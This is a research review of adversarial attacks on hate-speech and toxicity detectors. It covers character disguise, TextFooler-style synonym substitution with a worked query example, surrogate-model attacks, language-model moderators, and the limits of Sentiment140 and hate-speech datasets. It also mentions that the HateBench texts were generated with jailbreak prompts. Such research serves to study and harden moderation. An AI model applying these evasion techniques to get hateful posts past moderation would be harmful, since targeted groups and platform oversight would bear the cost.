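Gröndahl and colleagues then combined both changes, removing all spaces and adding the word "love". Scores fell to between 0.00 and 0.01 for the word-based detectors and to 0.52 and 0.55 for the character-based ones. Removing spaces alone had produced almost the same scores, so these results are weak evidence of the effect of adding "love". On Perspective, the combination lowered the scores of all nine of the 2017 sentences to between 0.15 and 0.37, below the researchers' cutoff of 0.40. They did not report how much each change contributed there.

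### Characters against words in German

Detectors built on BERT were still sensitive to spelling. *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German* (Khan, Shahid and Singh, 2022) compared character changes with word replacements on two German detectors. The attacks had full access to the detectors and used attention scores, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each token, to choose which words to change first. The character attack swapped, inserted or deleted letters, while the word attacks used a language model to suggest replacements.

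| Attack | Success, HASOC 2019 detector | Success, GermEval 2021 detector |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 73.1% | 93.5% |
| Words, looser limits | 8.49% | 60.3% |
| Words, stricter limits | 4.03% | 49.8% |

The stricter word attack had to keep the altered text very similar to the original, as measured by software, and could replace a word only with one of the same part of speech. The character attack had no such limits, so the comparison is uneven. But dropping the limits raised the word attack's success by only about 4 points on one detector and 10 on the other, far too little to match the character attack.

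The character attack's success rates need to be read with more caution, because the GermEval detector was a weak target that classified only 69% of unaltered texts correctly. Khan and colleagues also don't say whether their rates cover only hateful texts or include harmless ones that the attack caused the detector to flag. Some of the altered texts are conspicuous. One tweet they print as an example contains ten misspelt words, which most readers would notice even if they could still follow it.

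In a more recent test, by contrast, replacing words evaded detectors more often than misspelling them. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) attacked Perspective, OpenAI's omni-moderation service and TweetHate, an open detector. They used a fresh sample of 120 hateful texts written by language models, all of which the three detectors had flagged. DeepWordBug, which misspells the most important words, got 72% of the texts past Perspective and 67% past each of the other two. TextFooler, which replaces words, got 88% to 99% past the detectors. Whether characters or words are the better target evidently depends on the detector and on what each attack may change.

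Perspective's switch to reading bytes evidently did not protect it from an attacker who could query it repeatedly. DeepWordBug needed about 90 to 110 queries per text and received a score for each. Becker and colleagues checked ten altered texts per detector by hand and judged eight or nine of each ten to be as hateful as before.

### Random noise and deliberate disguise

Newer subword detectors cope fairly well with random errors, which often miss the words that decide the classification. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), an ordinary RoBERTa classifier still reached an F1 of 81.20% on tweets after random character insertions at a rate of 15%.

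Deliberate disguise can be much more damaging. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected the ways Korean internet users disguise text and turned them into automatic rules. In their English equivalents, one rule changes "crazy cat" to "krazy kat" and another changes "funny sentence" to "fnuny sentnece". They trained XLM-R, a multilingual subword model, on undisguised Korean. Its F1 was 95.06% on undisguised text but 53.66% on disguised text, close to what guessing would achieve on their evenly balanced data.

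That test was harder than one with a single misspelling because each disguised text combined two to four kinds of change, and Lee and colleagues disguised the harmless texts as well as the toxic ones. The low score may therefore reflect harmless texts that the model wrongly flagged as well as toxic ones it missed.

### Language models as moderators

Some language models handle simple changes to spelling and spacing well. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that includes hateful ones with altered spacing, digits or missing letters. On the three spelling tests reported for all the models, Llama-3 made errors on about 6% to 8% of the sentences, Flan-T5 on 19% to 25% and Mistral on 24% to 33%. Added spaces caused the most errors in all three models.

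Llama-3 had a low miss rate, but it flagged almost anything that looked hateful. It wrongly flagged 94% of the sentences that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. Such a model is hard to evade with a misspelling, but a platform would need to check its results before using them.

Ordinary training on hate speech doesn't necessarily help with disguised spelling. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) tested nine open language models before and after training them on labelled social media posts. Seven of the nine got worse on Mandarin, one by 12 points. Ng and colleagues suggest that the training posts contained too few of the disguises in the test, such as Mandarin words spelt in Latin letters. That can be only part of the explanation, because the tests in Singlish, Singapore's English-based vernacular, also included disguised spellings, and seven of the nine models improved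 on those tests.

The most extensive recent test, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also concerns Chinese. It gave 12 language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, original and altered versions of the same posts. One kind of alteration split characters into their visible parts, so that 加 ("add") became 力口. The other replaced those parts with similar shapes from other scripts. Two people shown only the altered forms identified the original characters 99% of the time.

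After alteration, the share of harmful posts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of acceptable posts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. The models still correctly classified only 75.7% of the posts they had originally got right. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points because the alterations also turned some wrong decisions into right ones. Performance fell more when Wang and colleagues altered the words that made a post harmful than when they altered the surrounding words. It fell most when they altered both, which raised the share of harmful posts missed by 12.5 points.

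These losses are much smaller than the collapse of the word-based detectors in 2018, though the languages, texts and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. When the models received the posts as text, warning them that characters might have been deliberately altered raised the share of correct decisions they kept by only 1 to 1.4 points. In many cases, a model recovered the intended message but still misclassified the post. Showing the models a picture of the post, so that they could use the characters' shapes as a person does, tended to help with look-alikes from other scripts but made split characters harder.

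## Replacing words with other words

Developers can undo many character changes before a text reaches the detector. A spell checker can correct "blocjhead", and a word segmenter, which finds word boundaries in unspaced text, can split "youareablockhead" into four words. Rusert and colleagues tested the combination from the 2018 experiments, removing all spaces and adding "love", on a detector made up of three neural networks. The share of offensive tweets it caught fell by 64 percentage points, but by only 33 once they added a segmenter.

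If someone writes "dunce" instead of "blockhead", neither tool has anything to correct. The attacker's difficulty is finding a word that readers will take as the same insult but the detector will score lower.

### How the search works

Many word-replacement attacks resemble TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It starts with the ranking described earlier, removing each word in turn:

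importance of word w = F(x) − F(x without w)

Here F is the detector's score for the class it assigned to the seed text. If removing a word changes the detector's decision, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new class's score, which moves that word up the list. It then drops function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would damage the grammar.

TextFooler takes the most important remaining word and collects up to 50 close synonyms, keeping those that are the same part of speech. It tries each one in the sentence and discards any result that a sentence-comparison model rates as too different from the original. If any of the remaining sentences change the detector's decision, TextFooler picks the one of these most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the detector's score most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if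 it runs out of words. Other versions of the attack also stop when they reach a limit on queries or changes.

Suppose the invented word-based detector gives "clumsy" a weight of 1.5, and the possible substitutes "dunce", "dimwit", "fool" and "awkward" weights of 4, 3, 1.5 and 1. "Blockhead" still has a weight of 4, and the other words here have none. With a threshold of 0.5, the search might run as follows:

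| Stage | Text sent to the detector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed text | that clumsy blockhead burned the soup | 0.97 |
| Ranking | that blockhead burned the soup | 0.88 |
| Ranking | that clumsy burned the soup | 0.38 |
| Ranking | four texts, each without one of the other words | 0.97 each |
| Replacing "blockhead" | that clumsy dunce burned the soup | 0.97 |
| Replacing "blockhead" | that clumsy dimwit burned the soup | 0.92 |
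| Replacing "blockhead" | that clumsy fool burned the soup | 0.73 |
| Replacing "clumsy" | that awkward fool burned the soup | 0.62 |
| Replacing "clumsy" | that ungainly fool burned the soup | 0.38 |

The search succeeds after 12 queries. Replacing "blockhead" with "novice" would have evaded the detector immediately, with a score of 0.38, but the similarity check should reject that change because the two words have different meanings. Even the successful version is milder than the original.

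Longer texts need more queries. Against BERT, TextFooler used 166 queries on average for film-review sentences of about 20 words, 1,134 for whole reviews of about 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. BERT's accuracy on the whole reviews fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% of the words changed. These figures count errors in both directions, so they don't measure evasion.

Average query counts can also leave out the longest searches. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), which tests ways to find the important words with fewer queries, averages queries over successful attacks only. Failed searches tend to be long because they try every permitted substitute, so an attacker would probably need more queries per text than that average.

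### Where the substitutes come from

The simplest source of replacement words is a thesaurus. Many attacks use WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, but its synonyms may not suit the sentence. In an example from Bespalov and colleagues, a WordNet-based attack changed "i smoke weed" to "i smoke smoke".

Word vectors are a second source. A program learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text, and the attack looks for words with similar vectors. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

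cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between two word vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. Ordinary vectors for opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are often close together because people use these words in similar sentences. TextFooler and ToxicTrap therefore use vectors that researchers have adjusted to separate synonyms from other related words. TextFooler accepts a replacement only if the cosine between its vector and the original word's vector is above 0.7.

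A third source is a masked language model such as BERT, which can predict a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. The predictions usually fit the grammar but may change the meaning, since "genius" fits "you are a ..." as well as "dunce" does. In one of Bespalov and colleagues' examples, such a model replaced an insult with "child". *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) tries to prevent this by hiding only part of the original word's vector, so that the prediction still depends on that word. This method's five suggestions for "stupid" were "silly", "dumb", "foolish", "useless" and "ignorant". Its suggestions for "dweeb" included "idiot", "baby" and "teenager".

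Insults are hard to replace because a close synonym is usually another insult, which is likely to appear in the detector's training data too. Of these suggestions, "idiot" keeps the insult but probably appears many times in a training set of abusive posts, while "teenager" might pass but is barely insulting. Rusert and colleagues expected ordinary synonym replacement to fail because it would put in less offensive words and lose the meaning.

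No detector recognizes every insult equally well, so replacing one insult with another can lower the toxicity score. In Bespalov and colleagues' opening example, replacing "idiot" in "The village idiot" with a cruder insult lowered the score from 93% to 0.07%, though a reader would find the new phrase at least as rude.

Replacing words can also work without feedback from the target detector. In the cyberbullying study, a separate classifier chose which words to change, usually one to three per post, and the substitutes were not selected for their ability to fool any detector. The share of bullying posts detected still fell significantly. But the paper acknowledges that this share also falls when a substitute removes the bullying, which the study checked for using automatic measures of similarity.

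### ToxicTrap on comments and tweets

Bespalov and colleagues tested ToxicTrap on three detectors. Two were trained on Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels. One of these only decided whether a comment was toxic, while the other gave it several labels. The third was trained on tweets labelled hateful, offensive or neither. The version of ToxicTrap they recommend combines word replacements with character changes such as look-alike letters.

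| Detector | Toxic test texts attacked | Success rate | Queries per text | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, toxic or benign | 60% | 99.3% | 48 | 6.8% |
| Comments, several labels | 65% | 98.8% | 49 | 7.0% |
| Tweets, three classes | 97% | 72.2% | 48 | 19.4% |

Only texts that the detector had classified correctly were attacked, and the success rates are shares of those texts. The 99.3% for the first detector therefore excludes the 40% of toxic comments that it had missed without any attack. The tweet result is weak evidence about hate speech in particular, because only 145 of the 2,042 toxic tweets in the test set were hateful and the rest were offensive.

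The share of words changed in tweets is well above ToxicTrap's stated limit of 10%, so the limit can't have applied to every tweet as described.

Replacing words accounted for most of the success. Without character changes, the rates were between 2.5 and 5.5 points lower. The source of the substitutes mattered more:

| Source of substitutes, words only | Comments, toxic or benign | Comments, several labels | Tweets |
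|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nearest word vectors | 86% | 84% | 34% |
| 20 nearest word vectors | 97% | 96% | 67% |
| 50 nearest word vectors | 98% | 98% | 70% |
| WordNet | 90% | 88% | 57% |
| Masked language model | 93% | 93% | 65% |

Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 50 raised the success rate by at most about three points but roughly doubled the queries needed for tweets, from 41 to 81. A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean better substitutes. In one tweet, the writer was glad that a band hadn't come back for another arena tour and used a swear word for the tour. ToxicTrap replaced the swear word with "lousy", and the tweet got past the detector. This counts as a success, even though the altered tweet is only a complaint about a concert.

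### Why the tweet detector held up better

The most likely explanation is the mix of training examples. About 83% of the tweets that the third detector learned from were toxic, compared with about 5% of the comments. A detector learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. In the invented detector, the constant b represents how common the classes are. Once the attacker has removed every sign of an insult, a sentence scores 0.12 if b is −2 but 0.82 if b is 1.5. In the second case, the attacker would also have to add signs of harmlessness. The third detector caught 97% of toxic tweets before the attack, which fits this explanation. Such a detector may also flag many acceptable tweets, but an attack on toxic texts alone can't reveal this.

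Tweets are also short, so replacing one word changes more of the overall meaning, and the similarity check is likely to reject more substitutes. This would help explain why five candidates per word were enough for most comments but only a third of tweets.

The tweet detector started from HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, whereas the comment detectors used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Because the models and the data both differed, the experiment can't separate their effects.

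Having three classes probably wasn't the main reason. ToxicTrap had to get each tweet classed as benign, but its goal was similarly strict for the multi-label comment detector, where it succeeded 98.8% of the time.

Some attacks on the tweet detector failed only because the search was limited. The more thorough beam search raised the success rate on tweets from 72% to 90%, but it needed 442 queries per tweet instead of 48. Someone with a copy of the detector could run that many. Ranking the words more carefully helped much less, raising the rate to 75% with 179 queries. Bespalov and colleagues had not yet retrained any of these detectors on altered texts.

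### Substitutes learned from deleted tweets

To find offensive wording that detectors miss, Rusert and colleagues collected 13 million tweets that were no longer online and removed those that their detectors flagged, which left 8.5 million. They reasoned that users or moderators had probably reported or removed some of these for being offensive. But tweets disappear for many other reasons, so most of the collection may have been harmless.

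They then continued training a standard set of Twitter word vectors on these tweets. To see what had changed, they looked up the 20 nearest neighbours of 59 offensive words. The first neighbour that would get past Perspective was on average 11th in the list with the standard vectors and third after the extra training. Some of the new neighbours were respellings that people already used on Twitter, so this method partly overlaps with changing characters.

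The attack chose its substitute words using a surrogate detector. Its main test used the 240 offensive tweets in the test set of OLID, a labelled collection. Accuracy here is the share of these 240 tweets that a detector flagged, so the total includes tweets it missed even before the attack. Before the attack, the four main detectors flagged 61% to 69%, and a simple list of offensive words flagged 54%.

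The drops of 11 to 46 points mentioned earlier are in this accuracy, and are not success rates as ToxicTrap defines them. The largest drop took one detector from 69% to 23%, a loss of two-thirds of the tweets it had caught. The smallest, from 61% to 50%, was a loss of less than a fifth. Attacks are often measured in different ways. An overview by Chai and colleagues lists some by success rate, others by accuracy after the attack, and one by the ratio of accuracy after the attack to accuracy before it.

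The deleted tweets added little. With greedy search, the average drop across all pairs of detectors was 28 points with the standard Twitter vectors and 26 with the retrained ones. The retrained vectors clearly helped against only one of the five targets, a detector built on BERT. Finding more evasive neighbours for a word evidently didn't increase evasion overall, perhaps because the standard vectors also offered a usable substitute among their 20 candidates.

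A detector's cleaning step made a larger difference. Two of the targets used BERT, but one lost 37 points on average and the other 26. Rusert and colleagues suggest that the first did worse because it deleted common function words before classifying a tweet, which removed context and made it rely more on the words that the attack was likely to change.

In a second collection, SOLID, accuracy fell by 33 to 69 points. The main detectors had flagged 93% to 99% of its offensive tweets before the attack, so their accuracy had further to fall. SOLID's labels came largely from classifiers rather than people, which may be why the detectors' initial results matched them so often.

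Readers could usually follow the altered tweets. Three crowdworkers rated each of 50 altered SOLID tweets. By majority vote, 35 were easy to read, compared with 37 of the originals. Another group compared the two versions and found that 31 altered tweets kept the full meaning, 17 kept part of it and 2 lost it. They judged meaning in general, not whether a tweet was still offensive.

### HateBench and its replication

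*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on hateful text written by language models. Someone running a hate campaign could use such models to produce posts in bulk and then alter each one automatically. Six models wrote statements about 34 groups, including religions, nationalities and people with disabilities. Many requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. After removing refusals, Shen and colleagues had 7,838 texts, 3,641 of which they had labelled hateful by hand.

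The attacks were tested on a sample of 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's text-moderation service and TweetHate had all flagged. The success rates therefore apply only to hateful texts that were fairly easy to detect. TextFooler was the most successful of the five attacks and changed 11% to 12% of the words. Another attack, which took its synonyms from WordNet, succeeded 88% to 93% of the time but needed about 460 to 500 queries per text.

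Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's newer omni-moderation service. They attacked the original 120 texts, a fresh sample from the same collection and a sample from a new collection. The table gives TextFooler's success rates, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Texts attacked | Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts, Shen and colleagues | 96.6% (329) | 97.4% (222) | 97.5% (207) |
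| Original texts, replication | 96.6% (322) | 99.1% (310) | 97.5% (207) |
| Fresh sample, replication | 88.3% (307) | 91.7% (218) | 99.1% (207) |
| New collection, replication | 91.7% (429) | 96.5% (296) | 97.5% (289) |

The replication confirms that an attacker who could see scores and send hundreds of queries could easily evade all three detectors. But the success rate depends on the sample. Becker and colleagues calculated that it was about six points lower on the fresh sample, averaged over several attacks and two of the detectors.

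They attribute part of this difference to how Shen and colleagues chose their texts. Texts that scored at least 0.055 on OpenAI's older detector could enter the sample, but during the attack any score below 0.37 counted as evasion. Six of the 120 texts therefore counted as missed before anyone had altered them. The published rates for that detector fit a total of 114 texts, so Shen and colleagues seem to have left these six out. The low cutoff may still have admitted other borderline texts that needed only small changes to evade detection.

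For the new collection, Becker and colleagues added three more recent language models to the original six, but only Mistral's produced any hate speech. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss produced none, and GPT-4, which had produced some for Shen and colleagues, no longer did. The hateful texts therefore came from Mistral's model and five of the original six. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the texts. When people checked its labels, about a fifth of the texts it had called hateful were not, so a few of the attacked texts may not have been hateful before they were altered.

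### Did the altered texts stay hateful?

The words that most influenced the detectors in HateBench were often the names of groups, so TextFooler frequently replaced them. The altered text may then no longer target a particular group. Three of the researchers therefore checked a sample of 30 altered texts for each combination of attack and detector, and passed those that were still hateful and still aimed at the same group.

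They then repeated TextFooler with a rule against changing words that refer to groups:

| Detector | Success, any word | Still equally hateful | Success, group words protected | Still equally hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 96.6% | 73.3% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| OpenAI text-moderation | 97.4% | 92.6% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| TweetHate | 97.5% | 85.7% | 95.2% | 100% |

Protecting the group words lowered the success rate but probably let more hateful posts past the detectors. For Perspective, multiplying the two figures gives about 71% without the rule and 81% with it. For TweetHate the estimate rises from 84% to 95%, and for OpenAI's detector it barely changes. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, but they show that an attack can have a higher success rate and still get fewer hateful posts through.

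The contrast was greater when a language model paraphrased the whole text. This got 82% to 94% of the texts past the detectors with fewer than 20 queries each, but only 35% to 44% of the paraphrases the researchers checked were as hateful as the originals.

Becker and colleagues checked only ten texts for each combination of attack and detector, so each text counts for ten percentage points. On the original sample, seven to nine of the ten texts altered by TextFooler were as hateful as before, compared with nine or ten when the attack could not change group words.

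The protected version evaded OpenAI's older detector 95.5% of the time and its newer one 82.5%, which is the clearest sign that the newer detector had improved. With no words protected, the attack succeeded slightly more often against the newer detector than the older one, but only seven of the ten altered texts checked were still as hateful as the originals. The newer detector may therefore have been right to let some of the altered texts through.

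### From a surrogate to the target

Hundreds of queries per post would be impractical on most live accounts, so Shen and colleagues also trained surrogate models to imitate the target detectors. They labelled about 5,800 texts with each target, trained a BERT or RoBERTa model on those labels, and ran TextFooler on that model. Each altered text then needed only one query to the target.

The surrogates agreed with their targets on 93% to 96% of unaltered texts. TextFooler evaded the surrogates almost every time, but only 21% to 50% of the altered texts also evaded the target (21% to 52% in the replication's fresh sample). Two detectors can agree on nearly all ordinary texts and still classify a text differently after a particular substitution. The surrogates were also trained on the same collection that the attacked texts came from, which favoured the attacker.

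About half of the 5,800 texts used to train the surrogate were hateful, so posting them on a social network to collect its decisions would lead to thousands of violations. Using fewer texts would mean fewer violations, but success against TweetHate fell from 50% to 23% when the surrogate was trained on 100 texts instead of the full set.

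## Sentiment140: what tweets labelled by emoticons can test

To test an attack, researchers need seed texts and a target model trained on labelled examples. Labelled hate speech is scarce because people have to read and label each text. Sentiment140 avoids this work by labelling its 1.6 million tweets according to the emoticons their writers typed. But an emoticon shows at best whether a tweet is cheerful or unhappy, so the labels can't identify tweets that attack someone.

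### How emoticons became labels

Go, Bhayani and Huang built the corpus for a course project at Stanford and described it in *Twitter Sentiment Classification Using Distant Supervision* (2009). Distant supervision means training a model on labels inferred from a convenient sign instead of labels assigned by people. Their program searched Twitter for tweets with happy or sad emoticons, collecting 100 every two minutes until it had 800,000 tweets of each kind. They discarded retweets, duplicates and tweets that contained both kinds of emoticon.

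They then deleted the emoticons, because a model trained with them would probably have relied on them more than on the words. "Missed the bus again :(" would become "Missed the bus again", labelled "negative".

Sentiment140 contains 1,600,000 training tweets and 498 test tweets, according to the catalogue of TensorFlow, an open-source machine-learning library. Each row gives the tweet's text, date and author, any search term used to find it, and a label of 0 for negative, 2 for neutral or 4 for positive. Go and colleagues found the test tweets by searching for topics such as products, companies and people, then labelled them by hand, so these tweets didn't need to contain an emoticon.

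Before training their own models, Sentiment140's creators replaced usernames and web addresses with standard tokens and shortened any run of a repeated letter to two. The shortening would partly undo an evasive spelling such as "blooooockhead". The public file doesn't include these changes. Sample rows on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, still contain usernames and the greeting "Heyyyy". Models trained on Sentiment140 may therefore react differently to the same altered word, depending on how their developers cleaned the text.

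Go and colleagues tested three standard learning methods. With single words as input, accuracy was 80.5% for maximum entropy (logistic regression), 81.3% for naive Bayes and 82.2% for a support vector machine. Counting words from ready-made lists of positive and negative terms gave 65.2%. These figures cover only the 359 test tweets that were positive or negative, so the gap between the best and worst learning methods is about six tweets.

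### Errors before any attack

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "sentiment140"* calls the emoticons "noisy labels". One sample tweet says that an early iPhone supports only Bluetooth audio devices. It is labelled negative, presumably because the writer added a sad face, but the remaining words don't express unhappiness. A model that classifies this tweet as positive is wrong according to the label, but a person shown the same words might make the same mistake. Another sample still contains "D:", a distressed face, so not all emoticons were deleted.

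*A :) Is Worth a Thousand Words*, a study with live users by Boia, Faltings and colleagues, found that an emoticon's sentiment agreed substantially with that of the whole tweet, but agreed with that of the accompanying text only slightly more often than chance. This is a particular problem for Sentiment140, which keeps the text and removes the emoticon. Still, models trained on it classify about four in five hand-labelled tweets correctly, so the text must carry a usable signal, and 1.6 million examples are enough for a model to learn from a weak signal.

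Simple models make many more errors. In a University of Toronto course, students use the corpus to train a model to guess which kind of emoticon a tweet contained. The course's small neural network adds up the vectors of a tweet's words, ignoring their order, and misclassifies about a third of the test tweets. Cai's *Sentiment Analysis of Tweets using Deep Neural Architectures* reports better results with more powerful models, including BERT, but the best F1 was only 0.853. An attack study that counted every wrong answer on altered tweets would include errors the model had already made on the original tweets.

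The hand-labelled test set contains 182 positive, 177 negative and 139 neutral tweets, but the training set has no neutral tweets. A model trained on it can only label tweets positive or negative, so it gets all 139 neutral tweets wrong. These make up 27.9% of the 498 test tweets, which limits accuracy on the full set to 72.1%. The support vector machine that scored 82.2% on the other 359 tweets would score about 59% on the full set.

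The training file is also sorted by label, with 800,000 negative rows followed by 800,000 positive ones. A model trained on only the first 10,000 rows can learn to label every tweet negative and still score 100% on any other rows from the first half. Testing an attack on those rows would measure only changes from negative to positive. The Toronto exercise avoids this by taking every 59th row, which gives about 27,000 tweets from both halves.

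### Negative tweets and hateful tweets

People do sometimes treat sentiment analysis as a way to find hate. Baselight's *Twitter Tweets Sentiment Dataset* reproduces the description of a collection from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. It begins with people who misuse Twitter to post hateful content, then asks readers to build a model that finds negative tweets so that Twitter can block them. Such a filter would block people complaining about headaches and miss anyone who was cheerful about being abusive. The invented examples below show why:

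| | Insulting | Not insulting |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Best day ever, the blockheads next door are moving out! | Best day ever, the sun is out! |
| Negative | Those blockheads ruined my day | This headache ruined my day |

A sentiment model can classify all four correctly without distinguishing insults from anything else. Suppose an attacker replaces "ruined" with "wrecked" in the headache sentence and the model's label changes to positive. The model has made a mistake, but a hate-speech detector should not flag either version. If the same change also fooled the sentiment model on the sentence about blockheads, a hate-speech detector that relied on the word "blockheads" would still flag that sentence.

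Sentiment also doesn't depend on whom a tweet is about. *Evaluation datasets for Twitter sentiment analysis* reviews eight hand-labelled collections and finds that most don't give separate labels to the tweet and to the things it mentions. In its example, "I love iPhone, but I hate iPad", the tweet as a whole is mixed but the opinion of the iPhone is positive. The review introduces STS-Gold, a collection that labels the two separately. Hate-speech detection needs this distinction because the same expression of disgust may be aimed at a tablet or at a religious group. But STS-Gold's labels record only what someone feels about a target, and a person may strongly dislike a group's policy without attacking its members.

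The words that matter may differ too. Researchers have used Sentiment140 to build word lists that score each word by the emoticons it appeared with. Because the two classes are the same size, the score comes down to

score(w) = log₂(positive tweets containing w / negative tweets containing w)

If friends often tease each other with "blockhead" and a smiley, the word might appear in 60 positive tweets and 30 negative ones. Its score would be 1, which makes it a positive word. A sentiment model trained on these tweets could treat the insult as a sign of positive sentiment, so an attacker trying to make a tweet look positive would have no reason to remove it.

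Sentiment models may also be easier to attack with synonyms, because a word like "terrible" has many substitutes that readers and moderators would accept, while an insult has few. Most sentiment attacks also try to change labels in either direction, from positive to negative or the reverse, whereas evading a detector only requires hateful posts to be classified as harmless. A high success rate against a sentiment model is therefore a poor guide to how often hateful posts would get past a detector.

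### Studies that attack both kinds of model

Few attack studies use Sentiment140 alongside hate-speech data, and those that compare sentiment analysis with hate-speech detection tend to take their sentiment texts from other sources. The survey by Alsmadi and colleagues treats the two tasks as separate applications, and the sentiment attack it summarises in most detail used IMDB film reviews.

*TCAB* (2022), a benchmark for methods that recognise attacked texts, covers both sentiment analysis and abuse detection. Its sentiment texts are 62,356 tweets about climate change and two sets of film reviews. For abuse, it uses comments from Wikipedia and independent news sites and a set of 24,783 texts called Hatebase. According to the paper, the benchmark includes sentiment analysis because it is popular with researchers, and abuse detection because it is more likely to face real adversaries.

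*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports attacks on offensive and hateful tweets alongside attacks on film and Yelp reviews, so readers can compare one method across tasks. But in its hate-speech test, the seed texts came from a collection labelled hateful or not hateful, while the model under attack was trained to recognise offensive language. If a tweet was offensive but not hateful, the model's correct answer would differ from the label even before the tweet was altered.

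### A gradient attack on tweet sentiment

In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) attacked a sentiment model trained on the Kaggle collection described above, which has 27,481 tweets labelled positive, neutral or negative. Their attack follows TextFooler but assumes full access to the model, so it can use gradients to find the important words. They altered only tweets that the model classified as negative, so the goal was one-sided, as it is when evading a hate-speech detector.

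They first corrected spelling, replaced slang and expanded contractions. The attack then averages the gradients of each word's tokens and puts the results on a common scale:

I(w) = (g(w) − μ) / σ

Here g(w) is the word's average gradient, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of g across all the words in the tweet. Words whose importance reaches a set threshold are candidates for replacement. Ranking the words takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, however long the tweet is.

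The attack looks up synonyms in Datamuse, an online word-finding service, and screens them much as TextFooler does, with a minimum similarity of 0.9. It compares each new version of a tweet with the previous version rather than the original, so after several replacements the tweet's similarity to the original can fall below 0.9.

The attack produced 5,046 successful texts, changing two words on average. Subedi and colleagues report that this is 64.86% of the tweets the model had initially classified as negative, which implies a total of about 7,780. That total isn't restricted to tweets the model had classified correctly. If the model had misclassified a neutral tweet as negative and the alteration changed the classification to neutral, the attack would have corrected an error but still counted as a success.

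An attack counted as a success if the model's confidence that the tweet was negative fell below 0.5, even if the label didn't change. With three classes, a model can give "negative" 45%, "neutral" 30% and "positive" 25%, so "negative" is still the most likely label. A platform that acted on the most likely label would treat the altered tweet the same as the original.

The fall in the model's accuracy, from 80.33% to 70.29%, gives some idea of how much these two rules matter. If both figures cover all 27,481 tweets, the model classified about 2,760 fewer tweets correctly after the attack, just over half the number of reported successes. The other successes would be tweets that kept their label, tweets that the model had already misclassified, or new errors offset by tweets that the attack accidentally corrected. Subedi and colleagues attribute the modest fall to their aim, which was to make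 stealthy, targeted changes rather than to lower accuracy. But a targeted change that turns a correct classification into an error lowers accuracy as much as any other.

The published examples of altered tweets are plausible as sentiment attacks. One changes "a terrible headache" to "a atrocious migraine", which any reader would still find negative. Another describes a picture as "awesomely iffy" instead of "pretty bad", which is odd but still unflattering. None of the examples is hateful; they are complaints about illness, the weather, a missing webcam driver and a bad photo.

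Subedi and colleagues nevertheless suggest that such attacks could let harmful content past social networks' filters. That would follow only if a platform used negative sentiment to identify harmful content, as the Kaggle description proposes. The experiment adds no evidence about hateful text, but it does show that someone with a copy of a BERT-based classifier can change many of its decisions by replacing a couple of words with synonyms. This agrees with ToxicTrap's results on toxicity.

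### Uses that don't depend on the sentiment labels

Sentiment140 can be more useful for this research without its labels, for example as text for training word vectors. The tweets contain slang, abbreviations and misspellings that are rare in newspapers or encyclopedias, so vectors trained on them may suggest substitutes that look natural in a post. However, the tweets date from 2009 and would lack insults and disguised spellings that came later. The collection is also small by current standards. The model attacked in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* had been trained on 58 million tweets before it was fine-tuned to detect offensive language.

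The corpus can also supply ordinary tweets, which are needed to measure false positives and are missing from collections of only hateful posts. A developer who adds a spell checker to a detector can run the detector on the same 100,000 tweets with and without the checker. If the checker turns harmless typos into insults, the detector will flag more tweets.

No one has checked these tweets for hate, however, so a flagged tweet isn't necessarily a false positive. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets on Twitter in 2022 were hateful. At that rate, Sentiment140's training set would contain about 4,600 hateful tweets, but the true number could be quite different because these tweets are 13 years older and all originally had an emoticon. One sample row on Hugging Face, from someone worried about a maths exam, apparently uses a word for gay people as a term of disgust. It is labelled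 only "negative", so someone would have to read it to decide whether a detector was right to flag it.

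## Labelled collections of hateful tweets

Researchers testing an attack on a hate-speech detector need seed texts that people have judged hateful, and Sentiment140 lacks these labels. Many published tests use seed texts from a few English tweet collections compiled between 2016 and 2020. The definition of hate differs between collections, so an alteration that counts as an evasion in one may not count in another.

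### The main collections

*Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) separates racist and sexist tweets from the rest. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) adds a class for tweets that are offensive but not hateful. OLID, presented in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019), labels tweets as offensive or not and records whom the offensive ones target. SOLID (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) extends OLID, and most of its labels come from models.

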